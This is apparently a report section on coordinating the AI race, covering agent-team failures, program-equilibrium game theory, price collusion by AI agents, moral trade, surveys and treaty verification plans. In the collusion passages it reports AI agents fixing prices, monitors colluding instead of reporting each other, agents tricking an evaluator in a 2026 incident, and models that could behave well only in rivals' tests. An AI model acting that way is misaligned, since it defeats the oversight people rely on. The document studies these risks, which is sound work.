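Agents can fail as a team even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Teams of one manager and eight programmers generally missed more cases to save money than a single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about 1 point.

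Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. They explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on that task, at 3 points, so a model's results on one task don't reliably predict its results on another.

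Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written statement of the whole system's safety requirements with a safety lead who could change anyone's code. The study covers only Claude models, but the problem is familiar from human organisations. AI developers could face it too, if each tested its own systems carefully but nobody was responsible for the combined effect of everyone's systems.

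Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to choose between a service that could handle six jobs and one that could handle two. When they all saw the same record of an earlier success, every agent chose the larger service in all 24 runs, and the smaller one went unused. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found a similar pattern with traffic warnings. Rival governments that relied on the same model might misread a crisis in the same way.

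### Agents that read each other's code

Similarity can also make cooperation possible. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, neither player can make its choice depend on the other's, because both choose at once. In open-source game theory, the players submit computer programs, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

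The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Suppose A and B both submit CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. The codes match, so both pace and each gets 1. If B submits any other program, A's program races and B gets 0 at best. Neither gains by switching programs, so they cooperate in a single round without an enforcer or the threat of later retaliation.

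CliqueBot is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a comment in one program's code would make two CliqueBots defect, even though it doesn't change what the program does. A program could instead simulate its opponent to predict its move, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

Barasz and colleagues avoid both problems with FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots provably cooperate with each other, although mutual defection seems just as consistent. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

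1. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will therefore cooperate. So if P is provable, P is true.
2. The FairBots can establish step 1 themselves by reading each other's code.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate. No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates without a proof that the opponent will cooperate too. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally. PrudentBot, a refined version, defects against such a program and gets the higher payoff.

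Real parties usually have only partial information about their rivals. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each program probabilities for which opponent it faced. A program cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least α, so a higher α means more caution. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it has complete information.

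With eight programs and α = 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 resulted in mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 0.14 at α = 0.5, and at α = 1 cooperation required complete transparency. These thresholds depend on the chosen programs and how they observe each other, but they suggest that better verification could have little effect until it reaches a certain level, and then greatly increase cooperation.

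Duclaux and colleagues also proved that partial transparency leaves the possible stable outcomes of the original game unchanged if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is then mutual defection. A developer could do this if its models could recognise a rival's tests, behave well in them and act differently elsewhere.

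### Why models and states are hard to read

A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote as instructions. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers, but nobody can yet use them to prove what the model will do in a new situation. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that even the best diagnostic methods cannot fully describe how these models turn inputs into outputs. Identical models can also receive different instructions, and changing the instructions alone greatly changed how models played the race game.

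Duclaux and colleagues count states' constitutions and published laws as programs. But officials interpret those texts, keep secrets, and can change their minds after a rival has read the texts. Even perfectly readable rules can have surprising effects. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) found formal institutions that cooperate when one would expect them to defect, and others that do the reverse.

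A model can try to get around a cooperation problem by writing a short program that acts on its behalf. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could tell from a program's code if it would keep cooperating with a cooperative partner for ten rounds. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time. Such programs might handle a narrow exchange, such as releasing test results once a rival releases its own, but they could hardly decide whether a new AI system is too dangerous to train.

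### Cooperation at the public's expense

In Cobben and colleagues' tests, the best outcome is the highest combined payoff for the two players. By that standard, two companies that fix prices are cooperating well. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents tended to cooperate in two kinds of competitive game when they had the opportunity. In one of them, producers compete over how much to sell, and cooperation usually means less output and higher prices.

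Such collusion can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices rose by 22 percent with two patient agents and 36 percent with three, but only 3 percent with five. Mixing language models with a different kind of learning algorithm prevented lasting collusion. However, firms may be able to strengthen collusion by tuning prompts for profit, which made it more stable in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026).

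AI agents can keep prices high without enforcing a cartel. Tran and Yu tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and observing whether its rival retaliated. Only one of nine prompted pricing agents retaliated. Several of the others set high prices by following simple rules that did not depend on the market. However, small models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to retaliate by matching its cuts, and in four of nine training runs this was enough to enforce high prices. Competition law targets agreements between people, so it may not apply to agents that keep prices high without an agreement.

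Collusion is more dangerous among AI systems whose job is to check one another. Each might gain by reporting the other's misconduct, although both would do better if neither reported. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the public needs the systems to defect by reporting each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports of a 2026 security incident in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator. Some ended their own runs to obtain information for the others, which seemed to go against their individual interests.

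These experiments don't suggest that agents that cooperate well will serve the public by default. Some conditions that prevent collusion, such as using different models or limiting what agents know about each other, also make useful cooperation harder. The right conditions therefore depend on the agents' job. Agents that negotiate a pacing agreement should be as open with each other as security allows. Agents that monitor it should run on different models, know little about one another, and report to people who can check their work.

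## Whether rivals can share a vision of the good

Game theory takes the players' aims as given, but rivals who all fear losing control of AI may still want very different things from it. Some hope for a recognisably human future, while others would be content for AI systems with quite different values to succeed humanity. Both groups can support the same safety tests, but they may disagree about what a system should be allowed to do once it passes.

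### How much agreement a deal needs

Rivals share a vision most strongly when they hold the same ideal. They may instead hold different ideals but agree on a range of futures they could all accept, or share only a wish to avoid catastrophe.

A common ideal would make cooperation easiest. Assadi points out that if each member of a group gains exactly when the group does, there is no collective action problem in the strict sense, though members can still fail to share information. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on an ideal soon, but hostile states have kept arms control treaties for decades because both sides feared the same thing.

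The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people agree on a particular result but not on the principle behind it. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a good example. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Its signatories included the American nationalist Steve Bannon and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, who probably agree on little else about the future.

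The philosopher John Rawls thought an agreement was fragile if each side kept it only because it could not win. He called this a *modus vivendi*. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other on those terms, and either would have stopped once it was strong enough. In what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, people with different religions and philosophies each find reasons in their own beliefs to support the same political rules, so they keep to them even when the balance of power changes. AI could change that balance quickly. The two kinds of agreement look much the same from outside until one side becomes strong enough to break the agreement.

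### Room for different ideals

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that no single society would be best for everyone. He proposed a framework in which people could found communities on their own ideals and leave them for others. In *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (2026), Ramsahoye asks how such a framework might fail once AI is very advanced. If the boundaries between communities are too open, one culture may take over the rest by force, by personalised propaganda or because its ideas spread best. If communities close their boundaries to prevent this, their members may be unable to leave, and a bad community could last indefinitely.

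Somebody has to maintain the boundaries between those extremes. Nozick expected a central authority to stop communities from invading each other and to protect the right to leave, which makes it a hegemonic enforcer with limited duties.

Duettmann (2025), in *Skim the Manual*, offers the Peace of Westphalia as a precedent that relied less on a central power. It ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648 by largely leaving religion to each state, and outside powers pledged to defend the terms. Duettmann also observes that an arrangement can last even if nobody thinks it ideal. Neither main American party would write the present US Constitution if given a free hand, but both fear what a convention to rewrite it might produce.

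Rivals could tolerate each other's uses of AI in the same way. One country might let AI systems run its schools while another banned them. Toleration works less well for the risks of building AI, because a system that escapes control in one country may harm all the others.

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill asks for agreement on society's next stage instead of its final form. (Forethought is a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He calls this next stage "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts aiming for viatopia with utopianism, which aims at a fixed ideal, and with "protopianism", which deals with the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks utopianism has a terrible record and protopianism gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive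 together.

MacAskill borrows Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want, and applies it to societies. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Rivals could plausibly all agree to that list and still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they would have to weigh abundance, which is a reason to speed up, against low risk, which is a reason to slow down. MacAskill also wants to keep a wide variety of futures possible, but a government that finds one of those futures abhorrent will want to prevent it.

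### Plenty and rank

In a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He called the hoped-for result Paretotopia, after "Pareto improvement", the economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A later article with the same title argues that the prospect of such growth would make greed less attractive if decision-makers understood it in advance.

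Suppose two actors each hold half of the world's resources, and each values every doubling of its own resources equally. Each can accept an even split of the future total or try to grab 90 percent of it. If a grab fails, the actor is left with what it has now.

| Growth in total resources | Doublings from an even split | Doublings from a successful grab | Grabbing pays if its chance of failure is below |
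|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5-fold** | 0.58 | 1.43 | 59% |
| **1,000-fold** | 9.97 | 10.81 | 8% |

The grab adds 0.85 of a doubling in both rows. With modest growth, that more than doubles the actor's gain, but with thousand-fold growth it increases the gain by less than a tenth, which is hardly worth a serious risk of losing everything else. A failed grab that started a war would leave the actor worse off than it is now, so even these limits overstate the risk worth taking.

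The argument is weaker for actors who want more than their rivals have, because half of a total a thousand times larger is no better for that purpose than half of today's. The article accepts that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". The argument also assumes that a country with a tenth of the resources can stay safe beside one with nine tenths, which the article considers achievable but does not show. A government that doubts this will fight for the larger share, no matter how rich the smaller one would make it.

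Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that some people may always want more, however rich they become. They might want more copies of themselves, or larger works of art in space than their rivals'. Billionaires already have more than they can easily spend on themselves, yet the paper estimates that they give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year.

### Trading across moral differences

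People who disagree about right and wrong can sometimes make a deal that improves the world by both their standards. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1 percent of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for the other's cause and gets a larger gain for their own.

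Even direct opponents can gain from trade. In Ord's other example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights campaign and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to its opponents. Their gifts would roughly cancel out, so both would do better by sending the $2,000 to a charity they both support. If two parties could achieve more together but disagree about whose project to choose, they can alternate, toss a coin or have one compensate the other. AI rivals with opposed aims might agree to stop spending on efforts that only offset each other's.

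Ord thinks lack of trust is the main obstacle, and he distinguishes two kinds of trust. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, and counterfactual trust that he would have eaten meat without the deal. Inspection can help with factual trust but not counterfactual trust. Reagan lacked counterfactual trust when he dismissed Gorbachev's moratorium on nuclear tests. Rivals may likewise suspect that an AI company offering to cancel a project had already given up on it. Paying for restraint also gives people a reason to start doing harm so that others will pay them to stop, though Ord expects buyers to withdraw if this happens often.

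A person's moral outlook also affects how far others can trust them. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, a person should break an unenforced promise if doing so would have better results and would not damage their reputation. Someone who thinks promise-breaking is wrong in itself is a safer partner. A rival that strongly believes in a good future could therefore be less reliable, if it comes to think that its own victory would do enough good to justify cheating.

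Forethought doubts that moral trade helps two parties much when each always wants more resources for its own ideal. If each controls one galaxy, even the best bargain would only double what each would have had alone, by filling both galaxies with something that suits both sides almost perfectly. Similar ideals can be the hardest to combine. Believers in two different gods, for example, may have less to trade with each other than with an environmentalist. Bargaining also invites threats, since someone can threaten to mistreat animals unless a person who cares about them pays. If anyone carries out such threats, the world may end up worse by that person's standards than if nobody had bargained.

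### Moral public goods

Larger gains are possible if many people put some value on the same thing. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) uses the term "moral public good" for something, such as less poverty in distant countries, that many people want to exist for moral reasons. In its main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of civilisations.

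If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations and each gets a value of 1. If everyone chooses civilisations, each gets

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000

So quite selfish people would all gain a thousand-fold by agreeing to spend everything on the shared good. But one person who cheats while the others cooperate gets

1 + 999,999 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1,001

Each person does better by cheating, whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that would solve it and found none that seemed reliable. One refusal ruins a contract that everybody must sign, and if only 90 percent must sign, each person hopes to be among the other 10 percent. People might even change their values so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought concludes that taxation by a government looks like the best method, so its proposal depends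 on an enforcer.

With only two rivals, a pact is worth joining only if each values the shared good more than half as much as its own project. With five, the threshold falls to a fifth. But five developers can sensibly use a contract that requires all five signatures, because each knows that its refusal would end the deal. Having fewer parties therefore makes a voluntary agreement easier to reach but reduces what it can achieve.

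People may also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. Forethought considers a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. By the same arithmetic, that person does ten times better in a pact with a billion compatriots than in one with ten billion people worldwide. Large gains from cooperation could therefore strengthen two national blocs without bringing them closer together.

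Forethought also discusses a way to remove free-riding without a tax, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If many others reason much as you do, your choice is evidence of theirs, so you cannot expect to cheat while they cooperate. The idea mostly concerns beings in distant parts of the universe or in other universes. It depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and it would help two rival governments only if each believed that the other's decision closely tracked its own.

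All these gains also depend on whether people spend more on a shared good when it becomes cheaper. Forethought notes that people today seem to give a fairly fixed share of their money to good causes, even when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar than they thought. If that continues, coordination would make the shared good cheaper, but people would not spend more on it. A group could also agree on something worthless or cruel, such as excessive punishment.

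### Values may drift apart

People with very different moral views already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought warns against reading much into this agreement, since these things help with almost any aim. People who support the same things now may want very different things once technology lets them do far more. For example, someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing a disease. With far more powerful technology, the first might try to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, which the second would consider a waste.

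Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A state or company that no longer needed anyone's trade or goodwill would face less of this pressure. So a rival's current values may be a poor guide to how it would behave after winning a race, even if it describes them honestly.

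Assadi gives some reasons to expect the opposite. People may fight less over consumption as they grow richer. Political opponents often disagree more about what works than about what is good, so better evidence could bring them together. If people can discover moral truths, they may come to agree on those too. Forethought replies that people could know what they would believe after long reflection and still decline to act on it.

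For the next few years, Assadi's point about evidence seems the most useful. Developers who disagree about pacing mostly disagree about how likely a loss of control is and whether a winner would keep its lead. They could settle some of these questions without agreeing on what a good life is.

If values stay different, Assadi sees two main obstacles to a bargain between rational parties. One is private information. The United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Cryptography may eventually let a state prove such a claim without revealing anything else. The other obstacle is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain. Some writers suggest that rivals could jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the shared design. Assadi cites a 2015 contest to write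 inspection software that looked legitimate but would accept fake warheads as real. The winning program could count an object containing very little nuclear material as a weapon.

### What the public wants

Opinion surveys show wide support for caution, though the wording matters. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 percent combines people who want to wait with people who never want the technology. The question also included no downside to waiting for proof, which makes waiting easier to support.

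Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, surveyed about 3,100 adults in spring 2025. Around four in five wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A similar share also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both caution and an American lead in AI, and an international agreement might force them to choose.

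In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the country's population. The question was also about everyday products, and someone who likes a translation app can still fear superintelligence. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and a median of 16 percent were more excited than concerned.

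The people building AI are more optimistic about it than the public. Pew found in 2024 that 56 percent of the American AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of all adults.

Surveys record what people think before they have heard each other's reasons. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants agreed on most of the rules. One rule that divided them would have put individual liberty and responsibility above collective welfare. A full vision of the good would have to answer similar questions.

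In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might support, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided.

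That is a modest advantage, and the participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. They also shared a country and a political system. Governments negotiating over AI would worry about who had built the mediator and whether its training favoured one side. The Cooperative AI Foundation's account of its 2025 retreat lists such bias among the dangers and recommends open-source tools for important decisions. It also describes pluralistic ignorance, a problem mediators might be well suited to, in which most people privately reject a belief but think most others accept it. If most developers would like to slow down but each thinks the others want to race, learning each other's real preferences would change what they expect of one another.

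### What governments say AI is for

The US government's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) promises the American people a golden age of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It also quotes President Trump's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" and calls for international AI rules to reflect American values.

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* three days later. It describes AI as a potential international public good that should benefit humanity, and calls for cooperation and more help for developing countries. Chinese plans for a domestic audience are more competitive. In October 2025 the Communist Party's recommendations for the next five-year plan called for China to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial uses of AI.

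The two governments' stated hopes overlap a good deal. Both want growth, better science and better public services, and abundance could give both countries all three. But only one country can dominate, and each government can describe a future that is good for everyone while still expecting to be in charge of it. The American text states the goal of dominance unusually directly. China's language about humanity is easier for other countries to accept, but it may also serve a bid for leadership, as American talk of universal values often has.

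### What hope adds to fear

Fear of a common danger is enough to start an agreement. But a government may fear its rival more than it fears AI, and more warnings of an AI catastrophe will not help if it thinks losing the race would be catastrophic too. A shared vision could help if it assured the loser of a tolerable future. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, and a credible promise to share the benefits would reduce that advantage.

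But the promise has to be credible, and a winner with overwhelming power could break it. Rivals would do better to divide some of the gains in advance, while neither knows who will be ahead, for instance by taking shares in each other's AI companies. Forethought notes that the result of any bargain depends on how power is distributed when the parties make it. This gives the side that expects to fall behind a reason to negotiate early, but the side that expects to win has less reason to agree.

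Hope also matters at the end of a pause. If researchers find a way to control advanced AI, the fear behind the agreement will fade, but the contest over how to use AI will remain. Two governments that had agreed only to avoid disaster would have no agreement left. They could keep cooperating without a common ideal, but each would need to know which uses of AI the other could not accept, and have some assurance that it could itself accept the rest.

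## Published plans and how they would detect cheating

Rivals who could accept each other's visions of the future still need a plan that each of them would carry out. A realistic plan has named actors, a way to detect cheating, a response to it, and a condition for ending the restraint. Its first step must be worth taking even if others refuse, because somebody has to go first. The 1946 talks on the atomic bomb failed partly because they lacked such a step.

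### Starting inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. In the first, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

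A single company can take the first step, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. Evaluators are useful even if no rival follows, because they may catch mistakes the company has missed. They could also verify compliance with a later agreement between companies. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two to learn to control models before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, though he does not want to stop training them.

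Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the fifth principle is pacing the frontier itself. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he wants to keep American export controls. A law like this would give US companies an enforcer, so each could slow down knowing its domestic rivals had to as well, but it would not bind companies in China.

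Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also supports the outline's provisions that let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm. But he doubts the strategy behind the outline. Amodei hopes a successful, careful company will lead others to copy its good practices. Mowshowitz argues that such a company also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

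### Treaties between the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before building superintelligence, so they want a halt that could last decades.

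The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and monitor those above 10²². Some models already public in 2025 exceeded the ban's limit, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored building.

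Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After one year of such progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in eight months, and after two years in less than three months. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

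An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could order an inspection of a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Since both members must approve, either could block an inspection of itself, but it would look guilty, and the other could still use its own spies and satellites. Responses to a violation would range from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

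The halt would end once researchers had, for example, a multi-year record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty and suggest starting with transparency measures.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a more permissive deal, Plan A, and presents it as a detailed scenario. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), capabilities grow quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s the two governments pause at models as capable as human geniuses so researchers can work on alignment, then allow millions of these models into use. The governments track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited sites.

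Plan A also requires both sides to show each other all their AI research. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as central to the plan, which starts with a crude emergency deal and develops it into a sturdier one. *5 Plan A scenarios* explains that much of the computing power would be in countries outside the deal, within military reach of the parties. A government that broke the agreement could therefore lose the computers it needed to benefit from doing so.

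Plan A can tolerate more cheating than MIRI's plan. Suppose there were 10 million H100s in the world and governments could not find 1.5 percent of them. Those 150,000 chips, working together at full speed, would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about two hours. Under Plan A, the legal models would be far beyond that limit, so a hidden project of the same size would gain much less of an advantage. But Plan A lets AI become far more capable while researchers are still learning to control it.

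Critics of Plan A mostly object to its politics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains how to monitor computing but has no procedure for making decisions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that access to American algorithms and time to catch up would attract China, but would probably make the deal unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The council proposed by Scher and colleagues settles who makes decisions, but the two governments would still have to strike the same bargain, and both would have to consent to every lasting change to the rules.

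### A shared laboratory or a mutual threat

Joint development would replace competing projects with one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. An international consortium would lead AI development, much as Baruch's authority would have controlled atomic energy. Scientists from each member country could watch the work from inside, and if the members shared the results, there would be less to gain from coming first.

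The members would still have to make sure that none of them ran a secret project, so they would need to track chips as carefully as the parties to a treaty would. They would also have to agree on who controlled the laboratory, an issue that was a large part of the Soviet objection to Baruch's plan. Hendrycks and colleagues say joint development has interested policymakers less than a national project to win the race. It may be more plausible as the last stage of another plan. Scher and colleagues, for example, include a globally monitored project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose.

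The AI safety researcher Hendrycks and his co-authors, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, prefer to begin with a threat. They argue that a state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the rival's project, and that because every state would expect this, none would try to gain it. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists to some degree. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities meant to trigger it.

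The standoff is not meant to last for decades. It would give states a reason to accept inspections, since a state that could show its data centres were harmless would be less likely to be attacked. If relations improved, the powers could develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

| Plan | Who acts | First step | How it detects cheating | Response | End of restraint |
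|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amodei's three steps** | Companies, then democracies, then rival powers | Evaluators inside one company | Evaluators' access | Legal penalties, if governments pass laws | Safety work catches up, perhaps in a year or two |
| **Plan A** | United States and China | A quick, crude deal | Chip tracking and open research | Loss of computers within the other's reach | Superintelligence in 2040 |
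| **Scher and colleagues' treaty** | United States and China, then all countries | Transparency measures | Chip tracking, inspections, informants | Sanctions, sabotage, then force | Proven alignment methods, perhaps after decades |
| **Joint laboratory** | A group of states | Needs partners from the start | Shared staff inside, chip tracking outside | Members would have to agree on one | The laboratory succeeds and shares the results |
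| **Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence** | Each major power | Spying and preparing cyberattacks | Spying, then inspections | Sabotage, then force | A slow, jointly supervised project |

### What each check can see

Every plan in the table depends on seeing what rivals are doing, and no single method shows everything.

| Method | What it can see | Readiness in 2026 | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
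| **Chip and data-centre accounting** | Where chips are and how much power they use | Possible with existing records, satellites and spies, but older chips are hard to find | The size and location of a country's computing, including military sites |
| **Inspection** | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Possible now, with inspectors on site | Trade and military secrets, unless access is limited |
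| **Evaluators inside companies** | Training methods, unreleased models and incidents | In use at Anthropic | Little, if the evaluators keep secrets |
| **Whistleblowers** | Hidden projects and the intentions behind them | Possible once laws protect them | Whatever the informant knows |
| **Hardware-enabled guarantees** | What each chip has computed | In development | Very little, if the design has no hidden flaws |

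New chips are the easiest to account for, because few factories can make advanced ones. Tracking only new chips would miss those that companies and governments already own, and Scher and colleagues argue that the number of unmonitored chips matters more than their share of the total. Governments could look for older chips through sales records, electricity use and informants.

Inspectors who know where a chip is must still find out what it is being used for. With the methods of 2025, chips needed much faster connections to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could prevent training but allow ordinary use by fitting slow cables. They could also repeat some of the declared work to check that a company had described it honestly. Scher and colleagues note that it is much harder to verify that a finished model is not doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor. In August 2025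 they judged that this difficulty hardly mattered yet, but by September 2026 Amodei was warning that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had greatly sped up progress. Under an agreement made now, inspectors would therefore have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive inspections.

Evaluators inside a company would see much more than an inspector who visits a data centre, including unreleased models. But they would not see projects the company ran elsewhere, and a rival government might not trust evaluators from the company's own country. China, for example, would have little reason to believe an American team that vouched for an American laboratory.

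Whistleblowers could fill some of these gaps. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are essential to the most advanced work. A secret project would need some of them, and any of them might share the fears behind the agreement. The draft treaty offers informants and their families asylum. Asylum would be most valuable to people in countries that punish dissent, but they would also find it hardest to leave.

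Hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to show that an AI chip has followed agreed rules without revealing the program or data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor that sits with the chip in a tamper-resistant case. It could confirm that the chip had followed the rules and block forbidden computations. To guard against hidden flaws, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two gave different results.

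The bloc that manufactured the devices might still try to slip in doctored ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in every thousand. This would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 doctored devices. By the same formula, the chance would be about 99 percent with 5,000 doctored devices and 10 percent with 100. The test therefore works well against large-scale cheating, but a single doctored device might be enough to steal a finished model.

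A government might also hide chips and claim to have lost them. If chips needed a regularly renewed licence to work, the other parties could insist that nobody renew the licences of the missing ones.

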